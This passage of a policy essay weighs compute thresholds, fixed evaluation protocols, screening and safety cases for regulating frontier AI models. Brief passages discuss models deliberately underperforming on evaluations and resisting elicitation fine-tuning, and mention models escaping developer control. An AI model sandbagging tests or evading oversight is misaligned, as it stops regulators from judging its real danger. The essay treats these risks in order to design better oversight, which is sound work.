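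Models closer to the cut-off are harder to classify. METR's estimates for one model ran from 11 hours to more than 270, so the choice of scoring rule would decide the result for almost any cut-off in that range. A developer can also look for an evaluator whose usual methods give low scores. Evaluations that let the evaluator choose the method may therefore fail only for models whose danger is in real doubt, which are the ones a regulator most needs to evaluate.

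### Whether a fixed protocol would be legible

If a regulator publishes a fixed set of test questions, developers can train their models to answer them, but if it keeps the questions private, developers can't calculate their own scores before release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, and think auditors need to keep some of their methods private.

Driving examiners handle a similar problem by telling learners which skills they will test and how the marking works, but not the exact route. A regulator could likewise publish the harness, the scoring rules and some sample tasks, keep the live tasks secret, and let a court inspect them in a dispute. Developers could then estimate their scores, though less exactly than merging companies can calculate the HHI. Such a test might be more legible than training compute in one respect. Bommasani and colleagues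 note that outsiders may be able to reproduce an evaluation, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computers.

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't help if a model deliberately underperforms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that advanced models may resist the fine-tuning evaluators use to draw out their abilities, and calls for ways to detect deliberate underperformance. If a model did this on a fixed protocol, everyone who reran the test would get the same misleadingly low score. The regulator can reduce this danger by requiring every evaluator to run the protocol while allowing them to also report higher scores obtained in other ways. Both sides could still check the protocol's result, but nobody should treat it as the most the model can do.

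### Whether certainty is worth the lost accuracy

The claim that certainty is worth more than the lost accuracy is the weakest premise, because missing a single model could be catastrophic and the metric could be out of date within months. Suppose one in twenty missed models led to a $10 billion disaster. Each miss would then cost $500 million on average, far more than the few million dollars saved in experts' fees.

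American export controls show how a metric can become outdated. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that commercial computers soon reached the cut-off, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". Training compute could easily become obsolete too, because it is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

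Defenders of fixed metrics can reply that their critics assume perfect evaluations. An evaluator the developer chose might miss dangerous models more often than a crude test would, as the German banks' underestimates of default suggest. A regulator that can tolerate extra false alarms can also set the cut-off low enough to make misses rare. This reply is good when false alarms do little harm and the metric still ranks models roughly by danger, but poor when a small model can be more dangerous than a large one or when a false alarm would keep a useful product off the market. So the premise may hold for a threshold that triggers registration but not for one that triggers a ban.

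### Which developers a law covers

A fixed number is especially useful for setting whom a law covers, because developers need to know whether it applies to them before they can plan to comply. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that in July 2026 Illinois adopted the same cut-off as California and New York, 10^26 FLOP. A federal executive order on a voluntary scheme instead left the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models the scheme covers. An official can react to a new kind of model faster than a legislature can, but developers can't work out for themselves whether their models are covered.

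Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis and will soon cover too many models. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, to develop a definition based on the relevant capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would treat equally capable models alike, however much compute they used. But it couldn't trigger duties that begin before a model is finished. Officials would also need a protocol for measuring the capabilities, so they would still have to decide what that protocol should fix. And covering 200 models wouldn't be too broad if all of them were dangerous.

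Congress is considering a similar approach in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set obligations according to what a system can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the federal proposals had become law as of Tam's autumn 2026 review, *United States*.

Brundage and colleagues count a system as at the frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best model's. Suppose the best score a year ago was 60. A model that scores 65 today is at the frontier, but it will drop out once the year-old record passes 65, even though its abilities haven't changed. A relative definition suits auditing, because people understand the newest models least, but it would suit a law about weapons less well. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that proxies such as compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.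 They also point out that a model with one dangerous specialism could score badly on general tests, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that model-based criteria become outdated quickly, and that the risks increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of company size would miss small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek, and include large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

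Measures specific to AI avoid some of these errors. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill based on a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework's rules apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Accountants can check both sums, so a definition based on companies can be as legible as one based on compute. But the law would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

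### Duties to register, report and test

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that compute and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but defend using them to decide who must register a model with the government, because a wrong proxy means some unnecessary paperwork for a company, while registration shows officials what the industry is building and gives them evidence for later decisions. They see ignorance about AI risks as a reason to adopt such duties rather than delay them.

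This defence of crude thresholds is persuasive for registration, but it weakens as the duties become more expensive. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a federal draft that would require audits every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. A legislature could keep a low fixed cut-off for registration and use a higher one, or an additional test, for audits.

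Training compute is also a poor trigger for duties that should begin after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute-threshold regime imposes a duty based on inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. It concludes that such thresholds can't govern what happens to a model after training. If a developer gives an old model new tools that let it work for days, legal duties would have to depend on some other trigger. That trigger could also be fixed, such as a stated rise in the model's score on a named test.

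### Blocking a model

A rule that blocks models can do great harm if it is too strict or too lax. Casper and colleagues say that substantive limits need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. But they think compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well.

Anthropic's draft bill uses fixed numbers to set its coverage but a different test for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, which is the scale of harm set in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

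Although these figures look like a metric, experts would have to forecast them, because no record can show how many victims a model will have. The judge could then have to choose between rival evaluations, as Leon had to assess rival economists in *AT&T*. He ruled almost seven months after the government sued, which could be far too slow for a near-term risk. Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in making models hard to block. But a demanding test also protects the public from losing a useful product because of a bad evaluation.

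*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position and recommends compute as the primary trigger for a pause, on the grounds that evaluations can't detect dangers nobody has thought to test for. That is true, but a compute limit would also miss unknown dangers in models below it, and it would stop harmless models above it. A compute limit is easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a routine test for release.

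Others would require developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a model is safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours this approach because it puts the burden of proof on developers instead of regulators. A law could specify which dangers the case must address and which tests it must report, without setting a passing score. A safety case can include evidence that a single score would leave out. But two reviewers may disagree about whether the same argument is convincing, so a developer can't be sure beforehand that its case will be accepted.

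The same guidance combines safety cases with thresholds and proposes a third result besides pass and fail. If the confidence interval for a dangerous ability overlaps the limit, evaluators should test a larger sample. This works well if more testing can narrow the interval, but it won't help if the uncertainty comes from disagreement about scoring, as with METR's estimates. For a decision as serious as blocking a model, the best arrangement is probably a safety case that must include the results of a fixed protocol, so that a developer can argue about what the score means but can't leave it out.

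### Evidence in a dispute

When an evaluation serves only as evidence, a court needs comparable results but no cut-off. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers. If each developer used its own test harness, a judge will struggle to tell whether the defendant's model was more dangerous or its test was more demanding.

They also quote legal advice warning companies that opposing lawyers could use internal documents about dangers as evidence against them. A developer free to choose its tests can follow this advice by skipping any that might produce an alarming score. A compulsory protocol removes that option, but the developer can still explain in court why the score exaggerates the danger.

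### A screen followed by an evaluation

A regulator can also use a crude metric, such as compute or a benchmark score, to decide which models to examine more closely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends running a cheap public benchmark first and paying experts for detailed testing only if the score suggests a dangerous ability.

Suppose there are 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A screen sends 39 models for evaluation, 9 dangerous and 30 harmless. The evaluation detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the evaluation is just as accurate on models that the screen sorted wrongly as on the rest, so it catches about 8 of the 9 dangerous models and wrongly flags 3 of the 30 harmless ones.

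The table compares this with evaluating every model, and with a looser screen that sends on all 10 dangerous models and 70 harmless ones.

| | Evaluations | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original screen, then evaluation** | 39 | about 8 | about 2 | 3 |
| **Looser screen, then evaluation** | 80 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| **Evaluation of every model** | 200 | 9 | 1 | 19 |

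With the original screen, about 8 of the 11 flagged models are dangerous. When the regulator evaluates every model, only 9 of the 28 flagged models are dangerous, because it tests many more harmless models and wrongly flags some of them. An official who has to act on a flag can therefore be much more confident in it if the models were screened first.

If each evaluation costs $1 million, evaluating the other 161 models costs $161 million and catches 0.9 more dangerous models on average, so each extra catch costs about $180 million. That is too much if a miss costs $100 million. If a miss costs $500 million, as in the earlier example, evaluating every model is worthwhile as long as each of the 16 extra false alarms costs less than about $18 million. But the looser screen is better still, because it catches just as many dangerous models with 80 evaluations.

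With the original screen, the regulator misses about two dangerous models. It evaluates one and gets the wrong result, which a second evaluation might correct. The screen clears the other, so the regulator never examines it and a better evaluation wouldn't help. A looser screen would catch that model only if it was close to the cut-off, and a small distilled model may be far below a compute cut-off. The regulator could also evaluate a random 16 of the 161 models that the screen cleared, for a one-in-ten chance of examining the dangerous one. Tips from employees and incident reports might improve those odds.

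In practice, the errors of the compute screen and the evaluation may not be independent. The harmless models that the screen flags for evaluation will often be very capable, which may make them harder to distinguish from dangerous ones. If the evaluation wrongly flags 20% of them instead of 10%, the false alarms double from 3 to 6. A developer that kept a dangerous model just below the compute cut-off to avoid the law might also have prepared it for the evaluation, in which case evaluating it might not reveal the danger.

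### Presumptions and combined tests

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, also has two stages, but the developer decides whether the second one happens. In the example, the developers of the 30 harmless models would have a strong reason to pay for evaluations and present the results. This saves the regulator money but lets developers choose their evaluators, so a fixed protocol matters more for a presumption than for a screen run by the regulator. Neither design triggers an evaluation of the dangerous model below the threshold.

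Adding a second test can help a compute threshold keep up with more efficient training. Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined tests in opposite ways. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model whose training compute could reasonably be expected to make it perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations did in 2024. Meeting either test was enough, so the bill would have covered models that reached this performance with less compute. It would also have continued to cover models after newer ones surpassed them, unlike the definition that Brundage and colleagues use.

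The final version dropped the performance test. It instead covered newly trained models only if they used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At the time, any run of that size cost more than $100 million, so the cost test made no difference. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more models.

A legislature could sensibly join tests with "or" for registration, since that reduces misses, and with "and" for expensive duties such as audits, since that reduces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues similarly doubt that a single metric can serve every purpose.

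### Keeping the measure up to date

A regulator can keep a protocol fixed for a time by publishing numbered versions, as the EPA in effect does with its air quality models. Suppose a developer starts testing in January under version 3, and version 4 comes out in June. The regulator could give the developer until September to finish under version 3, unless version 4 corrects a mistake that allowed dangerous models to pass. Before switching, the regulator should run both versions on the same models to recalibrate the cut-off.

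Evaluations can also show when a compute cut-off needs to move, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using them for this. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP now score as well on a dangerous task as models trained with 10^26 FLOP did when the legislature chose its cut-off, a regulator worried about that task has a good reason to lower the cut-off. The regulator only needs to evaluate a sample of models to find this out.

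A review also needs a default in case nobody acts. The federal draft that Broadband Breakfast describes would end its transparency and audit requirements after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date prevents an outdated rule from surviving through neglect, as the 65-decibel line may have done, but a deadlocked Congress would then leave no rule at all. Three years is also a long time for a compute cut-off, since compute for leading models will grow 64-fold in that time if it keeps doubling every six months, as Ansari reports it has.

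Officials can usually revise a regulation faster than legislators can amend a statute. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers a framework for deciding how specific a requirement should be in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards. For example, a statute could name the dangers it is meant to prevent, a regulation could set the cut-off, and a technical standard could contain the protocol. Even a regulation can take months or years to change in the United States, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. Congress can shorten this process.

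American courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In 2011 a court accepted the Energy Department's view that a motor of up to 3 horsepower could count as a "small electric motor", because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have to decide such questions themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore advises Congress to say explicitly that an agency may define "frontier model" and update the definition. If a statute lets the agency change only the number of operations in the threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to another metric when compute stops being useful. A broader power would solve that problem, but it would let unelected officials decide which models to regulate, and a court might rule that Congress had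 delegated too much authority.
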